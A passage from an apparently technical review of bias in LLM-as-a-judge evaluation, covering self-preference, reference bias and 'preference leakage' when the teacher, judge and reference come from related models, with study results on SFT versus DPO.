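The recalculated figures don't prove a family advantage, because the formula doesn't account for how good each family is in general. Claude's average, for instance, includes Claude 3.5 Haiku, which solved only about 20% of the puzzles overall. The last column adjusts for this by comparing each family's lead on its own puzzles with its average lead on the other three sets, as HEART-Bench does. After this adjustment, two families seem to gain and two seem to lose. With so few models per family, these results are too mixed to support a conclusion either way.

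ATAD also selects puzzles in a way that could hide an advantage. The model that writes a puzzle also tries to solve it. If it succeeds, it writes a harder version, and the process normally stops when it fails. This favours puzzles that are difficult for the model that wrote them, and they may be difficult for related models too.

In a different setting, *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves* (Xu, Agrawal and colleagues, 2025) did find that models have an advantage when translating texts they wrote. Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4 each wrote texts in less widely used languages, such as Bemba and Aymara, and all three translated them into English. A separate metric scored the translations without a reference. Each model ranked 0.09 to 0.24 places higher, out of three, on its own texts than on the others'. When the model that wrote the texts also judged the translations, which is a problem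 in its own right, the advantage grew to 0.26–0.55 places.

The models had also written reference translations of these texts, and doing so seems to have changed the texts, even though the scoring never used the references. When Gemini wrote only the Bemba texts, its translations of them had an average error score of 8.49. When it wrote each text together with a translation, the score fell to 2.73. Xu and colleagues suggest that a model avoids sentences it can't translate well if it must also supply the translation. A reference's author can therefore influence a ranking through the choice of test material, even if no judge or metric sees the reference.

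## When a judge favours its own kind of answer

Even without a reference, a judge still has a standard in the content and style it tends to produce when it writes answers itself. Self-preference is a judge's tendency to score its own outputs, or those of models in its family, higher than their quality warrants. Researchers can measure reference bias by swapping the reference text in the prompt, but to measure self-preference they have to swap the judge, because that bias comes from the judge itself.

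The earlier formula, S = Q + wR, covers both problems if R can also mean resemblance to what the judge would have written.

### The judge as an unseen reference

Deutsch, Dror and Roth (2022), in *On the Limitations of Reference-Free Evaluations of Generated Text*, made this link precise for automatic metrics. A translation system amounts to a function θ(x, y), which scores a possible translation y of a sentence x, plus a search for the translation that scores highest. A reference-free metric M(x, y) takes the same two inputs. It is therefore a translation system too, with a favourite output of its own:

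ŷ = arg max M(x, y)

Here arg max means the y with the highest score. A metric that uses a reference also needs r, which a system does not have when it translates.

The metric Prism-src uses a translation model as the judge, and its score is the average log-probability that the model gives the text. Deutsch and colleagues searched for the translations that score highest on this metric. One German sentence says that a man isn't ill but has a bad hangover, and the German word for hangover, *Kater*, also means cat. The search produced a translation saying that the man "has only one powerful cat". This scored −0.4, while the human translation scored −1.6 (closer to zero is better).

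Deutsch and colleagues then used the outputs each metric scored highest as references and scored real systems against them with reference-based metrics. The average correlation with the original metric's own scores was 0.95 for Prism-src, 0.92 for COMET-QE, which is trained on human ratings of translations, and 0.88 for QuestEval, which scores summaries. Scoring without a reference was nearly the same as comparing every system with one hidden text, so an output better than that text would lose points for being different.

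This argument has a gap, however, because every scoring function has some output it scores highest, and for a perfect function that output would be the best answer. The harm depends on how far the highest-scoring output is from good work. Deutsch and colleagues acknowledge that Agrawal and colleagues, in 2021, found no sign that Prism-src ranked systems too high for resembling its own output. They reply that the bias exists even if that study did not detect it changing a ranking.

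The argument applies less directly to a prompted language-model judge than to Prism-src, which scores a text with the same probabilities it would use to write one. A prompted judge writes a verdict, which does not necessarily favour the answer the judge would have written.

### Recognition or familiarity

An early explanation was that judges recognise their own work. In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) had GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 summarise news articles and then compare the unlabelled summaries. They had no human ratings of quality, so they checked for bias by adding together the rates at which two models chose their own summaries. If GPT-4's summaries beat GPT-3.5's 70% of the time, GPT-3.5's should win the other 30% whichever model is judging, so the two rates should total 100%. The total was higher for every pair of models.

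GPT-4 could also pick out its own summaries with 73.5% accuracy. Fine-tuning on summaries of 500 articles raised GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 above 90%, and the models that recognised their own work better also preferred it more strongly. Panickssery and colleagues suspected that recognition causes the preference, but their evidence was mixed. When they swapped the labels naming each summary's author, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 switched their preference to the summary labelled as their own on XSum, but showed no clear change on CNN/DailyMail. Models fine-tuned on unrelated tasks, such as counting vowels, showed the same correlation. This rules out recognition training as its source, but some third property could still cause both recognition and preference.

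Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2024), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, proposed familiarity instead. They measured it with perplexity, which is low when a model finds a text easy to predict:

perplexity = exp(−(1/n) Σ log p(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁))

Here n is the number of tokens and p is the probability the judge gives each one. A perplexity of 4 means the judge is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. Judges gave low-perplexity text higher scores than human raters did, whether or not the judge had written it.

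If a judge favours text that it can easily predict, it would tend to prefer its own answers even without recognising them, because models can usually predict their own text easily. It would also favour other systems whose text it can easily predict, such as a closely related model or a student trained on the judge's outputs.

### The same answers with different judges

*Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) tests the familiarity account across four families of open models. A judge from each family compared answers from every pair of families. With 194 prompts, six pairs, both orders and four judges, this made 9,312 judgments. No judge scored text it had written itself, so the experiment measures preference for the judge's own family.

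A judge's score for a family is the share of comparisons that family wins, counting a tie or a pair of contradictory verdicts as half a win.

| Family | Score from its own judge | Average score from the other three judges | Its own judge's average score for the other families |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 0.542 | 0.509 | 0.486 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 0.620 | 0.544 | 0.460 |
| Gemma 2 | 0.543 | 0.459 | 0.486 |
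| Yi 1.5 | 0.497 | 0.421 | 0.501 |

Comparing the first two columns of scores holds the answers fixed and changes the judge. Every family does better with its own judge, by 0.067 on average, and Yi's advantage is as large as Qwen's. The more obvious comparison, between the first and last columns, holds the judge fixed and changes the answers. It makes Qwen look heavily biased and Yi look neutral, but Qwen's answers were the strongest and Yi's the weakest, and the results of this comparison correlate with the families' ability at 0.95.

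The judges also predicted their own family's text much better, with a perplexity of about 2 compared with about 4 for other families' text. Awuni and colleagues tested how much this mattered with a regression that controlled for quality, style and length. Sharing a family with the judge had a coefficient of 0.299, which means about 35% higher odds of winning. When they added the probability the judge assigned to each answer, the coefficient fell to 0.116, or about 12% higher odds.

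Awuni and colleagues rightly call this 61% drop descriptive. Something else could make a family's text both easier to predict and more appealing to its judge, and adding a variable to this kind of model can change the coefficients even if that variable explains none of the bias. The probabilities also cover only the first 400 characters of each answer. Still, a general measure of similarity in style predicted nothing, so predictability seems to capture something more specific.

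Human ratings did not explain the effect either. On 248 comparisons with an agreed human verdict, adding that verdict to the regression moved the coefficient only from 0.370 to 0.382. But the two raters agreed only moderately, so their verdicts may have missed some difference in quality. The judges also named a different winner in 55.4% of pairs when the answers changed places. Counting each of those pairs as half a win probably hides some of the preference.

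A medical study found a similar pattern in much newer models. Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, used two models each from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Qwen. All eight answered 620 questions from practising doctors, and each then ranked the eight answers without knowing who had written them. The main measure compares two ranks for the same answer:

D = average rank from the other seven judges − rank from the model that wrote it

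If a model ranks its own answer third and the other judges rank it fourth on average, D is 1. D averaged 1.22 places and was positive for every judge, ranging from 0.32 for Qwen 3.8 27B to 2.94 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

A simple win rate would have been misleading. Claude Opus 5 ranked its own answer above 99.4% of rival answers, but the other judges also ranked its answers highly, and its D was only 0.97. Qwen 3.8 27B ranked its own answer above only 18.8% of rival answers, but that was still higher than the other judges ranked it.

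Judges also ranked their family's answers 1.27 places higher than outside judges did. That average includes each model's ranking of its own answer, and Ansari and colleagues say that they can't separate the two effects. Their published averages do allow a rough estimate. Let s be how much higher a model ranks its own answer than judges from other families do, and b the same for its sibling, the other model in its family. Then

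s − b/7 = 1.22 and (s + b)/2 = 1.27

because the sibling is one of the seven other judges in D and one of the two judges in the family average. If both averages weight every answer equally, s is about 1.4 and b about 1.2. A sibling would then favour the answer nearly as much as the model that wrote it, which suggests that most of the preference doesn't depend on a judge recognising its own text.

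Ansari and colleagues also varied the judging conditions. The main test gave judges five criteria, such as accuracy and completeness, which might have suited some models' style. When the judges ranked 100 of the sets without criteria, the average preference for their own answers was 1.26 places, and seven of the eight judges still clearly favoured their own. On another 200 questions, naming each answer's author reduced the average slightly, from 1.24 to 1.15, whereas a preference that depended on knowing the author should have grown.

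*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) found that author labels had a stronger effect. Changing an output's stated author shifted its scores even though the output stayed the same. The paper also removed style cues by having judges rate one another's selections instead of their prose. Self-preference was then no longer significant once the paper controlled for the quality of the selections and how strictly the judge scored.

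The paper counts this against the familiarity explanation, since a judge should find its own selections the most familiar. But Wataoka and colleagues define familiarity by how predictable the text is. If the preference depends on wording, it should disappear when the wording is removed.

### Deserved and undeserved preference

Comparing judges' scores for the same answer shows that they disagree about it, but not which judge is right. A model that recommends a certain drug will probably also credit answers that recommend it, and the model may be correct. Ansari and colleagues' physician review could help settle this, but it was incomplete.

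The main objection to studies of self-preference is that a strong model may favour its own answers because they are better. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, tested this on mathematics, multiple-choice and programming questions, where an answer key or a program can check the answers. Eleven judges compared their own answers with those of seven fixed opponents. To separate deserved from undeserved preference, Chen and colleagues used the questions where exactly one of the two answers was right.

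| Correct answer | Judge picks its own | Judge picks the opponent's |
|---|---|---|
| The judge's | Deserved preference | Mistake |
| The opponent's | Undeserved preference | Correct verdict |

When Qwen 2.5 72B picked its own answer in mathematics, it was right 96.6% of the time. But when its own answer was wrong and the opponent's was right, it still picked its own 86% of the time.

These figures are compatible because the model's own answer was rarely the wrong one. Suppose a judge has the right answer on 95 of 100 such questions. If it picks its own answer on all 95 and on four of the other five, 96% of its votes for itself are correct, yet it still picks itself on 80% of the questions it got wrong. Chen and colleagues found that stronger models were wrong less often but, when wrong, were more likely to pick their own answer, especially in mathematics and on the multiple-choice questions.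 Having the judge reason before its verdict reduced the problem.

The ground-truth label shows that a preference was undeserved, but not that it had anything to do with the author. A judge that has got a question wrong may be unable to recognise the right answer, and might accept anyone's wrong answer over it. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, checked this by replacing the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question, while keeping the correct opponent. Only the excess counts as self-preference:

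Δ = P(judge picks its own wrong answer) − P(judge picks another model's wrong answer)

They applied this to reruns of four earlier studies, including those by Chen and colleagues and Panickssery and colleagues. For tasks without an answer key, other models judged which answer was worse.

| Judge | Task | Chance of picking its own worse answer | Excess over another model's worse answer |
|---|---|---|---|
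| Llama 3.3 70B | Multiple choice | 65.4% | +23.3 points |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | Mathematics | 54.1% | +20.0 points |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Mathematics | 32.9% | −4.7 points |
| GPT-4 | News summaries (CNN/DailyMail) | 49.2% | −17.8 points |

Across 37,448 comparisons, general errors of judgment accounted for an average of 89.6% of the apparent self-preference. GPT-4 was less likely to pick its own weaker summary than another model's, which fits especially poorly with the early work on recognition. But some of the larger models still substantially preferred their own answers. The Qwen figure is based on only 20 questions.

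Open-ended tasks are harder to check because they have no answer key. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) uses "gold judgments" as a stand-in for true quality. When Roytburg and colleagues reran that study, they took these judgments from a majority vote of three models unrelated to the ones under test. More of the self-preference remained on open-ended tasks than in mathematics, but the three models may have biases of their own.

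The replacement test may also subtract too much. A replacement answer only has to lose to the same opponent, so it can come from the judge's own model family. Any preference for that family would then cancel out in the subtraction.

Even a judge's general errors can distort a ranking. A judge that treats a wrong answer as correct will reward every system that gives it, as a faulty answer key does. Yuan and colleagues' experiment with model-written keys found that models score higher when the key contains their own mistakes, and a judge's errors could favour related models in the same way. Roytburg and colleagues' result is good evidence that judges favour their own answers less than earlier studies implied, but it doesn't show that they are fair to systems that make different mistakes from theirs.

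### Precise criteria and human references

Breaking quality down into yes-or-no criteria gives a judge less room for taste. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, tested whether this removes self-preference. They looked at criteria that an answer had failed and compared how often the judge wrongly passed it:

ratio = rate of wrong passes for the judge's own answers ÷ rate for unrelated models' answers

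A ratio of 1 means no self-preference. On IFEval, a test of simple instructions such as "no commas", 11 of the 12 judges had ratios above 1, but Pombal and colleagues found a statistically significant effect for only two.

The effect was larger on LiveCodeBench, where judges had to say whether code would pass particular tests. GPT-5's ratio was 20, but it was right in 97% of its verdicts, and a ratio can be very high when its denominator is close to zero. GPT-5's failures may also have been harder to spot. When Pombal and colleagues grouped the cases by difficulty, the ratio fell to between 7 and 15 in the three groups where they could measure it. Some of the remaining effect could come from GPT-5 misreading a problem the same way when writing the code and when judging it. Roytburg and colleagues' replacement test would help to show how much.

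Medical advice leaves more room for judgment. On HealthBench, which has 48,562 criteria written by people, Pombal and colleagues used the majority verdict of five judges as the standard. After allowing for each judge's general severity, GPT-5 gave itself 4.6 points too many out of 100 and Gemma 3 4B gave itself nearly 11. The two Llama 4 models were stricter with their own failures than with those of unrelated models. In a separate test on IFEval, yes-or-no criteria produced much less self-preference than pairwise comparison.

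Pombal and colleagues also did not settle what causes self-preference. They found that it was related to a judge's ability to recognise its own outputs and to answer length, but only weakly to perplexity.

A human-written reference doesn't remove self-preference either. In *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias*, Koyama, Wada and colleagues (2026) had 12 models write captions for 4,500 images and score one another's captions, both with and without human captions as references. After adjusting for how severe each judge was and how well each model's captions did overall, they found that all 12 models favoured their own captions in both settings. The adjusted scores are in standard deviations, so they don't show how many points the preference was worth.

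Some measured effects of this bias are close to zero. In *RE-SEARCH*, Gao, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had models try to work out a published paper's main idea by asking yes-or-no questions. Three judges compared each guess with the paper's actual solution and scored it out of 10. They also measured how much a model's score rose when it had a list of possible ideas that included the right one. Leaving out the judge from the model's own family changed this gain by at most 0.08 points.

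This is weak evidence that the judges had no preference, because the gain is the difference between two scores for the same model. If a judge added half a point to every answer from its own model family, that half point would appear in both scores and cancel. The cancellation also makes the gain a fairly safe measurement.

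## Comparing training methods when the teacher also sets the standard

A judge that favours answers like its own may also favour a student that learned from it. The student can have a different developer and design, so an evaluator who checks only for self-preference could miss the connection. This matters most in comparisons of training methods, because some methods make the student imitate the teacher more closely than others.

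### Where the roles overlap

A language model can write the training answers for another model, write the references and judge the results. The evaluation is circular if one model or model family does at least two of these jobs.

Some of the examples below come from two studies. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) first looked at which models public leaderboards rank, then ran their own experiments. In *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth*, DeShong, Kannan and colleagues (2026) trained small models to coach dental hygiene students.

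| Jobs done by one model or family | Example |
|---|---|
| Teaching and judging | Li and colleagues found chatbots that had learned from GPT models, such as Vicuna, on leaderboards where GPT-4 was the judge |
| Teaching and writing references | DeShong and colleagues trained students on Claude's answers, and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol judged them against Claude's references |
| Writing references and judging | GPT-4 judges mathematics answers in MT-Bench against references it wrote, including answers from systems that did not learn from it |
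| All three | GPT-4o in *AI University* |
| None | DeepSeek-V3 taught the students in *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains*, and GPT models judged them without a reference |

A teacher that judges without a reference gives its students an unfair advantage only if it favors answers that share its own habits. When an outside judge uses the teacher's answers as references, the students gain an unfair advantage if the judge rewards resemblance to those answers. Both effects can occur when one model family supplies the teacher, the judge and the references, so the bonus wR in the earlier formula could be largest in that case.

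Preference optimisation adds a fourth role, the critic, which labels the better answer in each training pair. When the critic also judges the finished student, it applies the same preferences the student was trained on.

### Preference leakage

"Preference leakage" is Li and colleagues' term for the bias that arises when the teacher and the judge are related. They named it after data leakage, where test questions end up in the training data. In preference leakage, the student picks up the teacher's style, format and wording, and a related judge rewards these traits beyond what they add to quality.

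To measure this, Li and colleagues took 30,000 prompts from UltraFeedback, a public collection of instructions, and had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B answer them. They fine-tuned the same small model on each set of answers, which produced three students that differed only in their teacher. They did this with Mistral 7B and again with Qwen 2.5 14B, using the raw pre-trained models because the released chat versions might already have learned from another model's outputs.

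The students then competed in pairs on Arena-Hard, which has 500 questions, and AlpacaEval 2.0, which has 805. Each student's opponent was another student instead of the benchmark's usual fixed model, and all three teachers served as judges. These are the AlpacaEval results for two of the Mistral students:

| Judge | GPT-4o's student wins | Gemini's student wins |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 55.1% | 44.9% |
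| Gemini 1.5 | 36.8% | 63.2% |

The judges compared the same answers, and each preferred its own student overall. Li and colleagues summarise this kind of disagreement with a preference leakage score:

L = ½ [ (W(i, i) − M(i)) / M(i) + (W(j, j) − M(j)) / M(j) ]

Here i and j are the two teachers, and W(i, j) is the share of comparisons that i's student wins when j is the judge. M(i) is the average win rate of i's student across the two judges.

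If each student won 60% of its comparisons when its own teacher judged and 40% when the other teacher did, its average win rate would be 50%. Its win rate under its own teacher would be 10 points higher, which is 20% of the average, so L would be 20%. The real win rates in the table give an L of 18.4%.

When there are no ties, one student's win is the other's loss, and the formula simplifies. If a is a student's win rate from its own teacher and b is its win rate from the other judge, then

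L = (a − b) / [(a + b)(2 − a − b)]

When two students are evenly matched, a and b add up to about 100%, the denominator is close to 1, and L is the gap between the two judges in percentage points. When the students are unequal, the same gap gives a higher L. For example, if one judge gives the weaker student 20% and the other gives it 10%, L is again about 20%, although the judges differ by only 10 points.

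The next table averages the scores over the two benchmarks. It includes a later set of experiments that added Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

| Teachers, who also judge | Mistral 7B students | Qwen 2.5 14B students |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 | 23.6% | 27.9% |
| Llama 3.3 and Gemini 1.5 | 16.4% | 21.9% |
| Gemini 1.5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 11.8% | 14.8% |
| GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 10.4% | 11.7% |
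| GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 | −0.1% | 1.7% |
| Llama 3.3 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet | −3.5% | 0.9% |

Four of the six pairs show a clear effect with both students, but the size of the effect is less certain. Rewording the Arena-Hard judging prompt raised the score for GPT-4o and Gemini from 28.7% to 38.7%, while rewording the AlpacaEval prompt lowered it from 18.4% to 16.5%. Smaller students generally had somewhat higher scores. Li and colleagues suggest that small models may learn only the most common features of the training data, such as its format.

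The GPT-4o and Gemini pair also scored higher on Arena-Hard than on AlpacaEval. Li and colleagues suggest that this is because Arena-Hard has harder questions and a different mix of topics. Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues (2024) describe in *Style Outweighs Substance* how an Arena-Hard judge writes its own answer to each question before comparing the two it has been given. That answer could also raise the score, by acting as a reference and making resemblance to the judge more valuable. But the Llama and Gemini pair, with Mistral students, scored lower on Arena-Hard than on AlpacaEval, so the judge's answer can't be the whole explanation.

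### Disagreement between judges is not the same as error

Li and colleagues define leakage as a related judge scoring a student higher than an equally capable unrelated judge would. Their score is only indirect evidence of this, because it can show that two judges disagree in the direction leakage would produce, but not which judge is wrong.

Suppose GPT-4o's student should win a share q of its comparisons with Gemini's student. If GPT-4o as judge raises that share by x and Gemini as judge lowers it by y, the win shares they report differ by x + y. All of the bias could come from one judge. It is also possible that neither judge is biased, if the two models apply different but reasonable standards for a good answer and their students learned those standards from them.

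The near-zero result for GPT-4o and Llama is ambiguous for the same reason. Both judges may have been fair, making x and y both zero. Or Llama may have favoured GPT-4o's student as much as GPT-4o did, so the two biases cancelled in the score. A judge from another developer may therefore still be biased.

Human labels can help separate these possibilities. Li and colleagues had three annotators compare the students' answers to 100 AlpacaEval questions. Gemini favoured its own students most, followed by GPT-4o and then Llama, when measured against the annotators' majority verdicts. This is better evidence of error than the leakage score, but the sample is small and the annotators agreed with one another only 78.6% of the time.

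Li and colleagues also looked for an effect on a real leaderboard. They compared about 40 models' ranks on AlpacaEval 2.0, where GPT-4 is the judge, with their ranks on LMArena, where people vote. The three Vicuna models ranked an average of 1.33 places higher on AlpacaEval than on LMArena, and GPT-4 ranked one place higher. The differences are too small, and the models too few, to show much.

### How the teacher's habits reach the judge

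The judges were bad at telling which answers came from their own students. When asked which of two answers was their student's, GPT-4o was right 52.0% of the time, Gemini 44.2% and Llama 29.8%, where guessing would give 50%. Llama's result is far enough below chance to suggest that its choices depended on some difference between the answers, but that it linked this difference to the wrong source.

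The students' answers did differ recognisably. After training on some of them, BERT, a small text classifier, identified which of the three students had written the rest 82.4% of the time. The judges therefore seem to respond to the teacher's habits without identifying their source. This fits the evidence on self-preference, where the familiarity of a text seemed to matter more than whether the judge recognised it as its own.

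To find out which habits matter, Li and colleagues had another model, Qwen3 8B, rewrite the answers before judging without changing their meaning. For GPT-4o and Gemini, the leakage score fell from 17.5% to 9.0% when distinctive style was removed, to 9.8% when format was removed, and to 11.2% when the wording was changed. For Llama and Gemini the reductions were smaller, and changing the wording made almost no difference. Li and colleagues conclude that style and format matter most. But any rewriting also makes all the answers sound somewhat like Qwen, which may explain part of each reduction. About half the disagreement between GPT-4o and Gemini remained after rewriting, so the judges may also differ over content.

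The habits can pass through more than one model. In another experiment, Li and colleagues trained a second student on the first student's answers, without showing it the original teacher's text. The leakage score was still 19.3% when the first student answered prompts it had trained on, and 22.3% when it answered new ones. Knowing which model wrote a student's training data may therefore not be enough to rule out leakage, because that model may have learned from the judge.

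Leakage was weaker when the judge was a related model rather than the teacher itself. The leakage score was 8.9% when GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Pro judged students of GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash, and 2.8% when the older GPT-3.5 Turbo and Gemini 1.0 Pro judged them. Li and colleagues attribute the drop to greater differences between the older models and the teachers. However, weak judges make more random errors, which bring all win rates closer to 50% and would shrink the score even if the judges' biases were unchanged.

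### Copying answers and learning from labels

In the experiment most relevant to comparing training methods, Li and colleagues varied how the student model learned. The student was Mistral 7B, and GPT-4o and Gemini served as both teachers and judges.

| Method | What the teacher supplied | Leakage score |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | Answers to copy | 23.6% |
| DPO | Labels saying which of two answers was better | 5.2% |
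| In-context examples | Four question-and-answer pairs in the prompt, with no training | −2.7% |

This difference could change the result of a comparison. Suppose an SFT student and a DPO student both learned from GPT-4o, are equally good, and would each win half their comparisons against the same opponent under a neutral judge. If GPT-4o and Gemini err by equal amounts in opposite directions, a leakage score of 23.6% means that GPT-4o prefers the SFT student in about 62% of its comparisons, and a score of 5.2% means that it prefers the DPO student in about 53%. SFT would then appear nine points better with GPT-4o as the judge, and DPO would appear nine points better with Gemini.

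Li and colleagues did not compare the two students with each other, so this calculation shows only how large the distortion could be. The evidence comes from one student model and one pair of judges. The DPO students had also first learned from human-written answers, while the SFT students began with the teacher's answers.

The experiment also doesn't show that DPO itself leaks less than SFT. The SFT teacher supplied whole texts and the DPO teacher supplied only labels, so the result could come from either the training method or what the teacher supplied. In many DPO datasets, a strong model also writes some of the answers, and a student that learns to prefer those answers may take on their style.

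The amount of copied text seems to matter. When Li and colleagues mixed the teacher's answers with answers from humans or other models, the leakage score rose with the teacher's share of the mixture. They found no clear threshold below which the effect disappeared.

### Earlier comparisons of imitation and feedback

Researchers had noticed the general problem before leakage had a name. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande and colleagues found the gap between style and accuracy described earlier, but they compared imitators with the model they imitated, which left open whether imitation works as well as preference optimisation.

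In *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models* (2024), Sharma, Keh and colleagues examined a two-step training recipe that was common at the time. A base model first learned by SFT from GPT-3.5's answers, then by DPO from the preferences of a stronger critic, GPT-4. They suspected that the apparent benefit of the second step came from the stronger model rather than from the use of preferences.

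They tested this by training several base models on the same prompts in different ways. The two-step recipe usually beat SFT on GPT-3.5's answers alone, in some cases by more than ten percentage points. But SFT on GPT-4's answers matched or beat the two-step recipe for every base model. When GPT-4 supplied both the answers for the first step and the preferences for the second, the second step added little or nothing.

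GPT-4 judged all these comparisons. When Claude replaced GPT-4 as the teacher and critic, Claude was also the judge. Sharma and colleagues used the same model as critic and judge so that a mismatch between the two would not disadvantage students trained on feedback. They also used the same prompt for training labels and for evaluation. This should favour the feedback recipe, and they were surprised that it still didn't win.

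But the arrangement could also favour SFT, because the judge had written the answers that the best SFT students copied. Li and colleagues' results suggest this advantage may be large. We can't tell which advantage was greater. Swapping the judges, with Claude scoring GPT-4's students and GPT-4 scoring Claude's, would have been a useful check.

The finding may still be right, and Sharma and colleagues offer an explanation that does not depend on a biased judge. They simulated a problem with 100 possible answers of known quality. The teacher's answers were mostly around the 80th percentile and the student's around the 40th. One model copied 500,000 of the teacher's answers. Another learned from 500,000 pairs of the student's answers, labeled by true quality. The copying model gave better answers on average, because preference labels can only promote answers the student already produces, and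 the student produced few good ones.

Feuer and colleagues found a different problem, which can make preference optimisation look better than it is. They compared scores on Arena-Hard with scores on tests that have known answers. The table shows the change, in points, after DPO on three models that had been through SFT on different datasets.

| SFT dataset | Arena-Hard | World knowledge | Instruction following | Safety |
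|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu-SFT-Mix | +8.1 | −1.0 | +0.7 | +0.4 |
| Magpie | +22.8 | −1.8 | +1.9 | +5.0 |
| UltraChat | +4.6 | −1.8 | −2.0 | +0.6 |

In all three cases the judge's score rose while world knowledge fell slightly. Changes in instruction following were within the margin of error. DPO also improved safety, substantially for the Magpie model. GPT-4 had labelled the UltraFeedback preference data, and a later version of GPT-4 judged Arena-Hard. This relationship between the labeller and the judge could explain part of the rise in score. More generally, training a model towards a judge's preferences can raise its score without improving its quality.

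Feuer and colleagues also altered answers from the DPO-trained Magpie model and had a judge rescore them. Changing one important fact in each answer lowered the score by 13%. Making the answers as short as possible lowered it by 63%, and making them sarcastic by 96%. Most users would probably consider a false claim worse than a short reply, though few would want sarcastic answers.

An AI judge's preferences may overlap with people's, though. Across eight leading models, Arena-Hard scores correlated at 0.81 with human votes on Chatbot Arena (later renamed LMArena), but at only 0.51 and 0.40 with two collections of tests that have known answers. The voters may care about clarity or tone, which tests of knowledge don't measure, or they may be as easily impressed by style as the judge is. So even when independent tests show that a judge's score doesn't measure knowledge, the other qualities it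 rewards may still have value.

### When imitation makes a student worse

SFT can also reduce a student's abilities, even when the teacher is stronger. In 2026 experiments, Qwen models got worse at mathematics after training on everyday chat answers from Claude Opus 4.7 or GPT-5.5. With some pairings of student and teacher, the trained student did much worse than the original on competition problems, which need long chains of reasoning. Most students kept their scores on a multiple-choice knowledge test and on following simple instructions.

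The students most likely adopted a style of reasoning that they could not use well. Training each student a little further on answers it had generated before it was trained on the teacher's data usually restored most of its performance, even though those answers had nothing to do with mathematics. Removing the mathematics problems from the teacher's data made no difference, which also suggests that the students had not simply learned bad mathematics.

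This imitation problem is more serious than in the earlier examples, where a student came to resemble the teacher without gaining much quality, because here the student can also lose quality. If the evaluation consists of ordinary chat questions and the teacher is the judge, the student's score could rise while it becomes worse at hard problems. Evaluators would need to test it separately on those problems, using answers that don't come from the teacher.

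### Resemblance under an outside judge

The best evidence that imitation can bring real improvement comes from Shi and colleagues, whose training experiments used a teacher and a judge from different model families. They had DeepSeek-V3 answer 60,000 UltraFeedback instructions for about $40 and used the answers in two stages.

In the first stage, the student copied DeepSeek's answers through SFT. In the second, it wrote five answers to each instruction, and a scoring method picked the best and the worst. The student then trained on that pair with DPO. One scoring method was ROUGE, which measures word overlap, here with DeepSeek's answers as the references.

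GPT-4 judged the trained students' answers against baseline answers from GPT-4 on AlpacaEval, and GPT-4o did the same on Arena-Hard. Neither judge saw DeepSeek's answers. The table shows the results for Llama 3 8B.

| Training | AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Before training on DeepSeek's answers | 25.0 | 27.1 |
| SFT on DeepSeek's answers | 53.9 | 42.2 |
| Then DPO, pairs chosen by ROUGE | 56.4 | 52.1 |
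| Then DPO, pairs chosen by the student without a reference | 67.5 | 53.8 |
| Then DPO, pairs chosen by the student with DeepSeek's answer as the reference | 73.1 | 58.7 |

Rewarding simple word overlap with DeepSeek's answers raised the first student's Arena-Hard score from 42.2 to 52.1, nearly as much as having the student judge its own answers without a reference. A second student, based on Qwen 2.5 7B, rose from 56.5 to 67.4. The judge, GPT-4o, had not written DeepSeek's answers and could not compare the students' answers with them, so it can't have directly rewarded the students for matching a reference. Becoming more like DeepSeek seems to have improved the students' answers, at least as GPT-4o scored them.

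That qualification matters because GPT-4o may score DeepSeek's style highly regardless of quality. The near-zero leakage score for GPT-4o and Llama could also mean that models from different developers have similar stylistic biases. The gain from ROUGE was much smaller on AlpacaEval, at 2.5 points for the Llama student and 2.1 for the Qwen student. If word overlap had improved the answers generally, both benchmarks should have shown it more clearly. But in a similar experiment by Chang and colleagues, human evaluators rated students trained with BLEU about as highly as students trained with a preference model, so a judge's stylistic bias probably doesn't explain the whole gain.

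These experiments also help with the question Sharma and colleagues raised. Shi and colleagues compared SFT on DeepSeek's answers with DPO guided by ArmoRM, a model trained to predict human preferences, starting from the same Llama model. SFT scored higher on AlpacaEval (53.9 to 49.2) and slightly higher on Arena-Hard (42.2 to 40.4). With the Qwen model, SFT scored clearly higher on AlpacaEval and slightly lower on Arena-Hard. So copying a strong teacher can compete with preference optimisation even when the judge is from a different model family than the teacher.

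After SFT on DeepSeek's answers, Shi and colleagues' second stage, DPO without a reference, added between 11 and 17 points, depending on the student and the benchmark. In Sharma and colleagues' earlier experiments, feedback added almost nothing after SFT on GPT-4's answers. One possible reason for the difference is that GPT-4 was judging its own students, so it had already scored them generously after SFT. But the two studies also built their training pairs differently. Shi and colleagues took both answers from the student, while Sharma and colleagues paired one of the student's answers with one of the teacher's.

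Shi and colleagues repeated the training with references written by GPT-4o mini, a weaker model, to test whether the method depends on having an excellent teacher. This also put the teacher and the judge in the same model family.

| Training, with GPT-4o mini as the teacher | AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| SFT on its answers | 28.7 | 40.7 |
| Then DPO, pairs chosen without a reference | 42.6 | 41.7 |
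| Then DPO, pairs chosen with its answer as the reference | 44.4 | 58.3 |

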